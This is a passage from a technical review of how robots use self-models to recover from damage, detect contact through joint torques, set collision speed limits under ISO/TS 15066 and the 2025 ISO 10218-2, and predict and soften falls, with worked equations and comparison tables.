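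The damaged robot walks with its normal gait while one cheap motion sensor on its body records roll, pitch and yaw, the three angles that describe its orientation. Software simulates the same gait for many candidate bodies and scores each candidate $k$ by its total error over the recording:

$$F_k=\sum_{q}\Big(\big|\Phi^{\text{sim}}_k(t_q)-\Phi(t_q)\big|+\big|\Theta^{\text{sim}}_k(t_q)-\Theta(t_q)\big|+\big|\Psi^{\text{sim}}_k(t_q)-\Psi(t_q)\big|\Big)$$

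Here $\Phi$, $\Theta$ and $\Psi$ are the three measured angles. A genetic algorithm keeps the better half of the candidates, replaces the rest with mixed and altered versions, and repeats. With raw sensor readings, the correct body sometimes scored worse than a wrong one because of noise, delays and slippery ground, so the researchers filter out fast vibrations before comparing the angles. The search takes less than ten minutes and produces a list of missing parts that an engineer can read and a controller can use. The list does not include dead motors or faulty sensors, because the researchers exclude those faults.

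Farghdani and colleagues avoided exploratory movements because these might damage the robot further. The 2006 method instead seeks out the most informative movement. That is sensible for an intact robot on a bench, but if a robot has a cracked leg, the movement that best reveals the crack may be the one that puts weight on the leg, which could make the damage worse.

A robot can also relearn how its body moves without identifying the damage. Hu and colleagues trained a walking robot with 12 motors and a camera pointed at the ground. Its self-model uses five consecutive images and a motor command to predict how the body will shift and turn. About five times a second, the robot compares 100 possible commands and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A second network estimates from the images how the body actually moved.

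The researchers replaced the right hind leg with one whose last segment they had cut in half. The robot began veering to the right, and the gap between predicted and actual motion grew large enough to trigger an alarm. The robot then moved randomly for about 30 minutes, collecting 7,000 steps of new data. After retraining on this data, it could walk forward again.

Here the self-model detects that something is wrong and can predict the new body's motion, but it has no parameter for leg length. Half an hour of random movement is also a long time for a damaged machine, even with a gait generator that keeps the movements within a safe range. The robot measures its error with a network trained on the same simulated images as the self-model, so an unusual floor could cause errors in both at once.

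### Keeping the old self-model

Koos and colleagues' T-Resilience algorithm keeps a damaged robot's original self-model instead of building a new one. Most of the robot's body is unchanged, so the old model still predicts many movements correctly. The algorithm learns which predictions are no longer accurate.

The software searches the intact self-model for fast gaits. Now and then the physical robot tries one of them for three seconds, and the software records the gap between the predicted and the measured distance:

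$$T(c)=\big|F_{\text{self}}(c)-F_{\text{real}}(c)\big|$$

where $c$ is the gait. Suppose a gait that pushes off with the missing leg should cover 0.60 m but covers 0.10 m. The gap is 0.50 m. Another gait that holds the same leg in the air should cover 0.40 m and covers 0.38 m, a gap of 0.02 m. From such tests, a statistical model learns to predict the gap from the pattern of foot contacts in the simulation. The search then favours gaits that are fast in the self-model and also have a small predicted gap. It ends up avoiding the broken leg without ever identifying it.

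The six-legged robot had 18 motors. Each run used 25 physical tests and took about 19 minutes, only 6.3 of which went to the tests. The researchers tested the robot undamaged and with five kinds of damage, including an unpowered leg, a shortened leg and two missing legs, with five runs per case. In every damage case, the new gaits were faster than the standard gait.

They also built their own version of the 2006 method for the same robot. It used the same number of physical tests but took 250 minutes, mostly to run about a million simulations. It found no working gait in any of the four conditions they tried, including the undamaged robot. Some of the self-models had the wrong body. Others led to gaits that worked in simulation but made the real robot fall or walk backwards. This difference between what a model predicts and what the physical robot does is called the reality gap.

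The result is evidence against using the 2006 method on more complex bodies, but the test put the method at a disadvantage. The six-legged robot had more than twice as many motors as the 2006 robot, and the software had to estimate 30 body parameters from 25 movements. The team that proposed the rival algorithm also wrote the version of the 2006 method used in the test, and computers have become much faster since 2013. The 2006 method required less time moving the robot, 3.6 minutes, because it moved one leg at a time.

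An intact self-model can also be used to check the sensors. A simpler search method, which kept whichever gait seemed fastest, sometimes found gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance traveled. T-Resilience rejected such gaits because the measured distance was far from the self-model's prediction.

T-Resilience is weakest when the damage changes how the whole body balances. When the robot was missing a hind leg, it tipped over in about half of the 25 tests. The software discarded those tests, although they were strong evidence about which gaits to avoid. The final gaits were not reliably better than those found by the simpler search. Koos and colleagues suggest updating the self-model in such cases and then running T-Resilience with the updated model.

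### A map of gaits made before the damage

Most of those 19 minutes were spent searching for gaits and processing camera images. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues ran the search for gaits before the robot was damaged.

Software first tests millions of gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground, using five levels per leg, and keeps the fastest gait for each combination of levels. The map holds about 13,000 gaits with their expected speeds. It includes many that an intact robot would never use, such as gaits that barely use the middle left leg.

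When the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures the speed. The software then corrects the predictions for similar gaits as well. Leaving out measurement noise, the correction after a first test of gait $x_1$ is

$$\mu'(x)=\mu(x)+k(x,x_1)\,\big[v_1-\mu(x_1)\big]$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the speed that the map predicts for gait $x$, $v_1$ is the measured speed, and $k$ runs from 0 for unrelated gaits to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s and the robot manages 0.05 m/s, an error of −0.25. A similar gait with $k$ = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 m/s drops to 0.08 m/s. A very different one with $k$ = 0.1 drops only from 0.25 to 0.225 m/s, so the robot probably tries something like it next. One bad test can therefore rule out hundreds of gaits. The robot stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

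A six-legged robot recovered from four kinds of damage in a median of 66 seconds and eight tests. It then walked at 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 m/s using its standard gait. The same recovery method also worked on an eight-joint arm with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually in under 30 seconds.

After the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits that still had high predicted speeds in the corrected map were mostly the ones that used that leg least. The robot doesn't diagnose the damage, but an engineer who looked at the map could probably guess which leg to inspect.

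Short tests can mislead, and each one leaves the robot in a new position. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied both problems with a simulated six-legged robot that never returned to a starting pose between tests. Before the damage tests, the software learned how well gaits keep working over about 12 seconds of walking. Kim compared this approach with a method modelled on the behaviour map, using the same 24 gaits and 108 damage tasks for both. The share of tasks that ended with very poor walking was 27.8 percentage points lower with Kim's approach.

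The map-style method adds a bonus for uncertain gaits, because testing them is informative, whereas Kim's method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Removing that penalty made the final gaits worse. However, absolute scores stayed low after amputations. When a joint had merely locked, the old gait still worked fairly well, so trying alternatives tended to lower the average quality of walking during recovery, even though the final gait was better.

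### Adapting within a second

A robot that will fall on its next step can't take a minute to adapt. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a 12 kg four-legged robot to adjust while it walked. The robot's self-model is implicit, so nobody can read it directly.

Training takes place in simulation, in two phases. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 true values $e_t$, including the load, the strength of each motor and the friction of the floor. One network compresses them into eight numbers $z_t$, and the policy uses these with the robot's current state $x_t$ and previous action to choose the next action:

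$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t)$$

(This $\mu$ is a network, unrelated to the speed predictions above.) A real robot has no access to $e_t$. In the second phase, another network $\phi$ therefore learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This is possible because the body's response to commands depends on its condition. If the policy commands a knee to bend by 20° and the knee bends by only 15°, the load may be heavy or the motor may be weak. The network doesn't need to distinguish between the two, as long as its estimate makes the policy push harder. On the physical robot, the estimate updates ten times a second, and the robot carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate.

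Because the same eight numbers describe both the body and the floor, they can't identify what has changed. When the robot stepped onto an oily sheet, two of the numbers changed and stayed changed. The researchers could interpret this because they had poured the oil.

Half a second of memory is enough to adapt to a slippery floor or a heavier load. But in training, the motors never lost more than 10% of their strength, so losing a leg was far outside what the network had practised. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the memory to as much as 18 seconds and trained a single network on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The memory also carries over between attempts, so the network can use a fall in one attempt to adjust how it moves in the next.

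The same network then controlled several physical robots that it had not trained on. After the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs within two to three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place at first, then after seven to eight seconds began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. The researchers demonstrated these recoveries but did not report how often each one succeeds.

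Adapting to damage is harder for heavy robots. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues point out in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) that small robots often compensate with quick, forceful steps, which a heavy machine can't make. The policy for their 68 kg robot can therefore also change the rhythm of its steps to cope with motors that suddenly lose power. During training, one part of the system receives a list of which joints work, and the controller learns to reproduce a compressed version of that information from the robot's own sensors. They tested the policy on uneven ground in simulation, but only on flat ground with the real robot.

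Other learned controllers have coped with larger losses. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* describes a 2026 experiment in which a four-legged robot crossed flat ground on its forelegs with both hind legs switched off, and rocky ground on three legs. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), a robot built from modules kept moving even when only one module remained. It moved forward more than with its original controller, although it takes little movement to beat that controller when most of the body is gone.

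### Which route is better?

The figures below come from different robots with different damage, so they show orders of magnitude and can't rank the methods.

| Method | Needed after the damage | Prepared beforehand | What an engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2006 robot | 16 movements | A self-model learned from 16 earlier movements | The new length of the limb |
| Farghdani and colleagues | A recorded walk and under 10 minutes of computing | A fast simulator | Which leg segments are missing |
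| Hu and colleagues | 7,000 steps in about 30 minutes | Simulated images and movements | That motion no longer matches prediction |
| Koos and colleagues | 25 tests in about 19 minutes | A simulation of the intact robot | Which gaits fail |
| Cully and colleagues | About 8 tests in 1 minute | Millions of simulated gaits | Which gaits fail |
| Kumar and colleagues | Half a second of walking | 1.2 billion simulated steps | Little without further tests |
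| Liu and colleagues | Seconds of walking, sometimes several falls | Training on about 100,000 simulated robots | Little without further tests |

Implicit adaptation is much faster once the robot is walking, because the learning that requires heavy computation has already happened. Liu and colleagues put the computation for this learning at 500 times that needed for a controller for one robot, though the amount per robot is small when the network serves thousands of designs.

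A robot with an explicit self-model needs more time after the damage, but its planners and load checks can then take a missing leg into account. A control network that makes the robot limp well doesn't give them that information. It might even hide the problem, since an operator who sees the robot walking could send it to carry its usual load on three legs.

A self-model can also adapt quickly. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft robot wrist from plastic lattices and damaged it with scissors and heat. They list 54 places where a lattice can be cut or melted. Damage at up to three of these places gives 26,290 possible conditions, far too many to record, so they trained a model on a sample of damaged lattices and selected a varied set of its predictions. After new damage, the software finds the weighted mix of these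 predictions that best matches a few seconds of force measurements. This reduced the error in predicted forces by 90%. The method needs a force sensor or a known weight for reference, and it doesn't identify which strut broke.

A controller can also combine speed with a readable diagnosis. In *FT-WBC* (2026), a four-legged robot with an arm has a separate fault estimator that outputs a predicted fault vector. The software uses this vector to adapt the robot's posture so that it stays stable while the arm works. An engineer could also log the vector, but like the list of missing leg segments, it can only describe the kinds of fault its designers included.

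### Has anyone compared them fairly?

The closest test is a simulated comparison by Kumar and colleagues. They trained one controller to estimate the eight compressed numbers and another to estimate the 17 physical values directly, with the same network design and rewards:

| What the controller used | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Compressed numbers from the true values | 76.2% |
| Compressed numbers estimated from recent movement | 73.5% |
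| No estimate, trained to tolerate variation | 62.4% |
| Physical values estimated from recent movement | 56.5% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the physical values is difficult and unnecessary for good walking. The table supports this for half a second of ordinary walking. Explicit estimates led to worse results than no estimate at all, presumably because the policy acted on wrong values. However, the best controller received the true values in compressed form, so accurate knowledge of the body and floor did help but was hard to obtain. Unlike the 2006 robot, the explicit estimator also could not choose informative movements, and none of the simulated robots had lost a leg.

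In a second comparison, by Liu and colleagues, their long-memory network averaged 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal on ten simulated robots that were new to it. A controller that received a description of each robot's joints and links, but had only a short memory, averaged 0.78. Much of the difference comes from one two-legged robot without ankles, on which the network scored 0.87 and the other controller 0.07. Without that robot, the averages are 0.97 and 0.86, and on two of the three four-legged robots the controllers scored almost the same. The controllers differed in both memory and body knowledge, so the result can't show which mattered. Testing a controller with both a body description and a long memory would have separated the two effects.

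The 2013 test on the six-legged robot used real damage, but both methods searched inside a simulated body, and the test came before the fast implicit controllers. None of these three comparisons tests an explicit and an implicit method on the same damaged robot, with the same amount of movement time, and scores both diagnosis and walking. Such a test would also need to count falls during recovery. In T-Resilience's hardest case, the robot tipped over in about half of the tests, and on a 68 kg machine each fall could cause more damage.

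## How can a robot foresee that a movement would hurt someone?

A self-model of shape can predict that an arm will touch a person, but not how hard. The force depends on mass and speed, so the robot also needs the dynamics layer of its self-model. Before a movement, it can use that layer to calculate how hard a collision would be and choose a speed that keeps the force below a limit. During the movement, it can compare the torques in its joints with those the model predicts and treat a difference as a sign of contact.

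### Detecting contact from joint torques

Suppose a robot holds its 2 kg forearm level, and the forearm's centre of mass is 0.2 m from the elbow. Gravity exerts a torque of 2 × 9.81 × 0.2 = 3.9 N·m, so the elbow motor must supply the same torque to keep the forearm still. If the motor is supplying 8.9 N·m and the forearm isn't moving, the extra 5 N·m must be countering an outside force. A hand pressing down with 10 N, half a metre from the elbow, would produce that much torque.

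A moving arm also needs torque to accelerate, and its joints exert forces on each other. The full equation is

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

where $q$ stands for the joint angles, $M$ for the arm's inertia, $C$ for the forces between moving joints and $g$ for gravity. The motors supply $\tau_m$, and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the torque from outside. Solving for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ looks easy, but it requires the acceleration $\ddot q$. Most robots measure only joint angles, and calculating acceleration from angles amplifies the sensor noise.

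Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, recommend a method from their earlier work that avoids this problem, the momentum observer. It tracks the arm's momentum, $p = M(q)\dot q$, which depends on speed but not on acceleration. Differentiating $p$ and using the identity $\dot M = C + C^\top$ gives

$$\dot p = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}} - \beta, \qquad \beta = g(q) - C^\top(q,\dot q)\,\dot q$$

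The software adds up the momentum that the motors and gravity should have produced and compares the total with the momentum the arm actually has. The scaled difference is the residual $r$:

$$r(t) = K\Big[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t (\tau_m - \beta + r)\,ds\Big]$$

Differentiating this, and assuming the self-model is exact, leaves

$$\dot r = K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

The residual therefore follows the outside torque with a short delay that depends on the gain $K$. With $K$ = 50 per second, the residual reaches 63% of a sudden, steady push after 20 ms.

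The residual has one value per joint, which helps locate the contact. A push on the fourth link can load the first four joints but not those beyond it, so the last joint with a clear residual marks the link someone touched. Haddadin and colleagues tested this with a seven-joint arm. A person blocked the fourth link by hand while the arm was moving, and the residuals at joints 2 and 4 rose above their thresholds. The software identified the correct link, and the arm stopped in about 200 ms.

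### Missed contacts and false alarms

In practice the residual is never exactly zero, because of sensor noise, friction and errors in the self-model. The robot therefore needs a threshold. Haddadin and colleagues set it by running the robot without any contact, recording the largest residual at each joint and adding a small margin:

$$\varepsilon_i = \max_t |r_i(t)| + \varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$$

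The robot reports a contact when $|r_i| > \varepsilon_i$ at any joint. This rule prevents most false alarms if the test movements resemble the robot's later work. A less accurate self-model leads to a higher threshold, so the robot misses more contacts.

In the hand-blocking experiment, each joint's threshold was 5% of its maximum torque, which is 9 N·m for the second joint. A steady push that puts 8 N·m on that joint would never cross the threshold. With $K$ = 50, a sudden push that puts 20 N·m on it would cross the threshold after about 12 ms.

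A higher gain makes detection faster, but it lets more noise through. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) addresses this trade-off by adding motion sensors to the joint measurements. Errors in the self-model usually change slowly while a hard impact is sudden, so a filter that keeps only fast changes can also help by allowing a lower detection threshold. This filter would miss a slow squeeze, so the robot has to monitor the unfiltered residual as well.

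A threshold on joint torque, however low, cannot detect a force that loads none of the joints. If someone pushes on the hand of a fully stretched arm, straight towards the arm's base, the arm's structure carries the force and the joint torques hardly change.

A load that is missing from the self-model causes the opposite problem. When Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4 kg mass to the arm without telling the controller, the software reported a downward outside force of 23.5 N, which was the weight of the mass. The residual alone doesn't show whether the robot is holding something heavy or a person is pulling on its gripper.

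### Why detection is too late for a hard impact

Haddadin and colleagues also drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The contact lasted about 10 ms, and the software detected it about 5 ms after it began. Part of the delay came from the flexible joints, which transmit a blow to the torque sensors late. In simulation, almost immediate detection required a gain of at least 500 per second, but noise and model errors limited the gain on the real arm to between 25 and 75 per second.

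A robot that detects a collision can still keep its arm from pinning the person against a wall. But to limit the force of the first blow, it has to be moving slowly enough before contact.

### From a pain limit to a speed limit

The usual rule for choosing that speed comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification titled *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the rule step by step, treating the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them to represent soft tissue.

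1. The robot arrives at speed $v$, and the person is standing still. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is $v_* = \dfrac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$.
2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is $\tfrac12\mu v^2$, where $\mu = \dfrac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$ is called the reduced mass.
3. That energy is now in the spring. A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/(2k)$.
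4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within a limit $F_{\max}$:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The force limits are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. They pressed slowly, so the results apply to sustained contact. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the force on most of the body, but no extra force on the face, forehead or skull. The body's stiffness also varies, from 10 N/mm at the abdomen to 150 N/mm at the skull, according to Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, a guide for engineers who install robots.

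Take a brief blow to the chest, with illustrative values of 280 N for the force limit, 25 N/mm for the stiffness, 40 kg for the body and 7 kg for the robot. The reduced mass is 7 × 40 / 47 = 5.96 kg, so

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{5.96 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.73 \text{ m/s}$$

These values are close to the ones in use. For a robot mass of 5.5 kg, they give a speed of 0.80 m/s, and Zanella and colleagues' results for an arm of that mass imply about 0.88 m/s.

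In this example, the force peaks about 24 ms after the first touch. An arm that needs 200 ms to stop would still be moving at close to full speed by then, so the limit has to be correct before contact.

### The same arm with 5 kg in its gripper

The 7 kg in the example is the arm's effective mass, the mass a person would feel in a collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the whole load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 14 kg of moving parts therefore has an effective mass of 7 kg when its gripper is empty and 12 kg when it holds a 5 kg part.

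Suppose nobody enters the new load, so the controller still allows 0.73 m/s. The reduced mass is now 9.23 kg, and the predicted force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k} = 0.73 \times \sqrt{9.23 \times 25{,}000} \approx 350 \text{ N}$$

That is 25% over the limit. With the correct mass, the controller would have allowed only 0.58 m/s.

The result is worse if the person has a wall behind them, because a trapped chest can't move back with the blow. The spring then absorbs all of the robot's energy, and $\mu$ becomes the full robot mass. The contact may also last longer, so the stricter limit for sustained contact applies.

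| Force on the chest at 0.73 m/s | Person free to move back | Person trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper (7 kg) | 280 N | about 300 N |
| Unrecorded 5 kg load (12 kg) | about 350 N | about 400 N |
| Limit | 280 N | 140 N |

ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit when a body part is trapped, but Zanella and colleagues criticize it for still calculating the allowed speed as if the person could move back. The error is small for the chest but large for light body parts. For a 7 kg robot and a trapped forearm, which the specification counts as 2 kg, its formula allows about 2.1 times the speed allowed by a formula that assumes the forearm can't move back.

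The robot could detect on its own that its self-model is missing the load. The residual that detects contact would show a steady downward force of 49 N as soon as the gripper lifted the part. The robot could then pause, convert this force into a mass of 5 kg, update its self-model and lower its speed limit before moving on. It would have to check, perhaps with a camera, that the force didn't come from a person leaning on the gripper. Raising the contact threshold until the load no longer set off an alarm would be a poor solution, because the robot would then miss light contacts and still move too fast.

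### Effective mass depends on the pose

Half the moving mass plus the load is only a rough estimate of the mass a person feels in a collision, which also depends on the point and direction of contact. If a uniform 6 kg rod swings on a hinge at one end, a person feels a mass of 2 kg when hit by its tip and 8 kg when hit by its middle. The rod doesn't give at all when pushed straight towards the hinge, as if its mass were infinite.

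For a whole arm, the effective mass at a contact point in direction $u$ is

$$m_u(q) = \big(u^\top J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^\top u\big)^{-1}$$

Here $M$ is the same inertia matrix as in the contact detector, and $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. An error in $M$ therefore affects both the detector and the speed limit.

Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm, across its workspace and in 20 directions at each position. With the pose-dependent mass, the speed limit for a brief blow to the chest averaged 1.55 m/s. With the rough estimate, the average limit was 57% of that. A more accurate self-model therefore usually lets the robot work faster. In some poses, however, the true effective mass is higher than the rough estimate, so a speed limit based on the estimate is too high.

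Knowing which part of the body the robot might hit makes a bigger difference. Without that information, the robot has to assume it could hit the face, which limits the Panda to about 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person could be trapped. Most industrial installations use fixed worst-case limits like these, partly because systems that track people are expensive and not yet reliable enough.

### What the 2025 standard took over

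In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. According to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, the revision incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016. It has clauses on limiting power and force and on setting the payload, and an annex on validating such applications by testing. Another annex has the same title as the ISO/TS 15066 annex that contains the contact limits. It is "informative", which means it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

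Inmotion says the force and pressure limits did not change, but robots that rely on limited force must now be tested against them. It also lists a change of payload as a typical reason to repeat the risk assessment. Zanella and colleagues likewise describe the revision as reaffirming the core practice of ISO/TS 15066.

The 2025 text no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, with its tool, workpiece and program, can qualify as collaborative. This fits the payload example, in which the same arm exceeded the limit only when its gripper was full.

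The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home. The pain data come from healthy adults and may not apply to children or frail people.

### Limits based on injury

A robot can also base its speed limit on injury instead of pain. *On making robots understand safety* (2012), by Haddadin and others, converts knowledge of injuries, including damage to soft tissue, into a form that a controller can use. A program called a motion supervisor limits the robot's speed according to the effective mass, speed and shape at each point on the robot that might strike someone. Shape matters because a rounded elbow and the corner of a gripper can do very different damage at the same speed.

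Injury data vary less between people than reports of pain do. But Zanella and colleagues point out that existing energy limits for injury come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries. Pain begins before injury, so a limit based on pain is more cautious, but it may slow the robot more than is needed to prevent injury.

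Both kinds of limit are based on a simplified model of the body, so engineers also measure real impacts. COVR, a European robot-safety project, published a procedure for checking whether the force and pressure of a robot's impact stay within the limits. The result applies to the load and tool that the robot carried during the test.

### Humanoids and learned policies

Recent work on humanoids has concentrated on detecting contact, and there is much less evidence about injury. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) explains why detection is harder on legs. Even in a two-dimensional model, a contact has three unknowns: two components of force and the position on the leg. But a leg with two joints supplies only two torque readings. Many combinations of force and position fit those readings, so the robot needs another sensor.

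*Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* (Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin, 2017) emphasizes that a humanoid also has to keep its balance after it detects a contact. It can't just freeze, as a fixed arm can.

The speed limit offers little protection if the robot falls on someone, the most common event in the humanoid incidents described earlier. The chest values above allow even an extremely heavy robot to move at 0.28 m/s. When a rigid pole 1.3 m tall topples from upright, its tip reaches about 2.3 m/s after tilting only 30°. A humanoid's controller can't easily slow a fall once it has started, so the robot has to predict the fall.

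Learned policies can use the same contact detector as other controllers. In *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022), a policy selects movements from a camera image and the position of the robot's hand. When the output of a momentum observer exceeds a fixed threshold, the robot switches to a controller designed for contact. A force sensor measures the expected contact at the hand, which helps distinguish it from unexpected contact elsewhere on the arm.

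Another option is to give the policy an energy budget, which roboticists call an energy tank. Each action that adds energy to the robot draws on the tank, and once the tank is empty, the controller can't add more. Zanella and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning agent that learned its task within such a budget, and argue that the limit can hold during training as well as afterwards. Even a small amount of energy can cause a dangerous jerk if the robot releases it all at once, so some controllers also limit power.

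### Harms that the speed limit misses

Force limits assume a certain contact area, and a sharp tool concentrates the same force on a much smaller one. A force of 280 N over 10 cm² gives a pressure of 28 N/cm², but on a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm² it gives 2,800 N/cm². The self-model would need to include the tool's shape as well as its mass. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, applies the limits to contact with the tool and the workpiece as well as the robot. Zanella and colleagues found no controllers that actively manage the contact area.

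A robot that carries a pan of hot oil at 0.5 m/s may satisfy every force limit and still burn someone if the oil spills. BSI similarly contrasts a small, hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is more dangerous, but a model based only on mass would rank the tissues as the greater danger.

The formula covers a load only while the robot holds it. A 5 kg part that falls 1 m lands with about 49 J of energy, about 30 times the chest limit in the example, which corresponds to 280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.6 J. To foresee harm from a dropped part, the robot would have to predict that its grip will fail.

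A person who moves unexpectedly can raise the predicted force, because $v$ in the formula is the speed of the robot relative to the person. If someone steps towards the 7 kg arm at 1 m/s while it moves towards them at 0.73 m/s, the predicted force is about 670 N. Even if the arm is still, the force is about 390 N, well above the limit. Haddadin and colleagues note that people can move about ten times as fast as a typical robot with high gear ratios, so no robot can guarantee in advance that it will avoid them.

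## How can a robot foresee damage to itself?

Robots damage themselves on very different timescales. A hard knock does its harm within tens of milliseconds, a fall takes about a second, a motor overheats within seconds or minutes, and a gear wears out over many hours. A self-model can help predict each of these, but only an early warning is useful:

$$t_{\text{lead}} > t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{move}}$$

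The lead time $t_{\text{lead}}$ is the time between the warning and the damage. The robot has to start its response ($t_{\text{switch}}$) and complete it ($t_{\text{move}}$) in that time.

### Predicting a fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two networks to a Unitree G1 humanoid. One predicts falls, and the other takes control when a fall is coming. Fifty times a second, the predictor receives the body's tilt and rotation speed and the angle and speed of every joint. It also keeps a running summary of earlier readings, which helps it tell a brief wobble from a real loss of balance.

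The training data came from 81,920 simulated walks with pushes, slips, trips, faulty sensor readings and delays. The researchers labelled the first two thirds of each recording as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling. They left the part in between out of the training because it is unclear exactly when an imbalance becomes a fall. When the falling label covered the last 0.2 s, omitting this part cut false alarms from 0.35% to 0.06% of stable states and lengthened the average warning from 0.18 s to 0.41 s.

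| Part of the recording labelled as falling | False alarms | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last third, with nothing left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

If the robot has to swing an arm through 90° (1.57 rad) to shield its head, at an average of 5 rad/s, the swing takes 1.57 / 5 = 0.31 s. The controller updates every 0.02 s, so the robot needs a warning at least 0.33 s before impact. A lead time of 0.41 s leaves 0.08 s to spare. With 0.29 s, the arm would still be about 13° short when the robot landed. These lead times are averages, so even with 0.41 s, some warnings would come too late.

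*Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023) notes that longer warnings generally bring more false alarms. At 50 checks per second, a robot makes 180,000 checks an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would give 108 false alarms an hour. Any of them could make a robot that was walking normally throw itself to the ground. The rate in ordinary walking is probably much lower, because the recordings were full of deliberate disturbances. Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they pushed the physical robot, but they don't say how many times they pushed it.

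They describe the predicted falls as unavoidable, but their labels show only that the robot fell under one walking controller. Another controller might have kept it upright. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) predicted falls of Digit, a 1.6 m two-legged robot, when it was pushed while standing. In simulation, the warning came 1.17 s before the fall on average, and switching controllers at that moment prevented 97% of the falls. With that much warning, a robot could first try to stay up and fall protectively only if that failed.

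### Landing on the sturdy parts

SafeFall's second network learned to fall by reinforcement learning, with penalties for contact forces, forces inside the joints, and torques beyond the motors' ratings. The contact penalty is roughly

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iF_i+0.3\,\max_i\,(w_iF_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the contact force on part $i$ beyond that part's own weight, $N$ is the number of parts in contact, and $w_i$ expresses how fragile the part is. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shoulders and shins 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. One newton on the head therefore costs as much as 2,000 N on the torso.

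The robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body lands first, brace itself with its elbows and flip its hands away from the floor. Sometimes it turns its waist by 180°, which no person could do. The researchers compared it with three other responses in over 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
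| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The paper's main results, reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in torque, come from a comparison with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. Damping, in which the motors resist movement without holding a pose, is a fairer baseline because engineers commonly use it. Compared with damping, the reductions are 59% in force and 57% in torque. On the physical robot, peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22% lower than with damping.

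SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy that uses vision to help a humanoid fall protectively and stand up again on varied terrain.

*Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues at Disney Research, 2025) also lets the user choose the robot's final pose, such as one from which it can easily stand. The reward at first favours a soft impact, then gradually shifts towards the chosen pose. The weights assigned to body parts reflect where the robot had broken before: 1 for the pelvis and legs, 2 for the elbows, 3 for the shoulders and 4 for the head.

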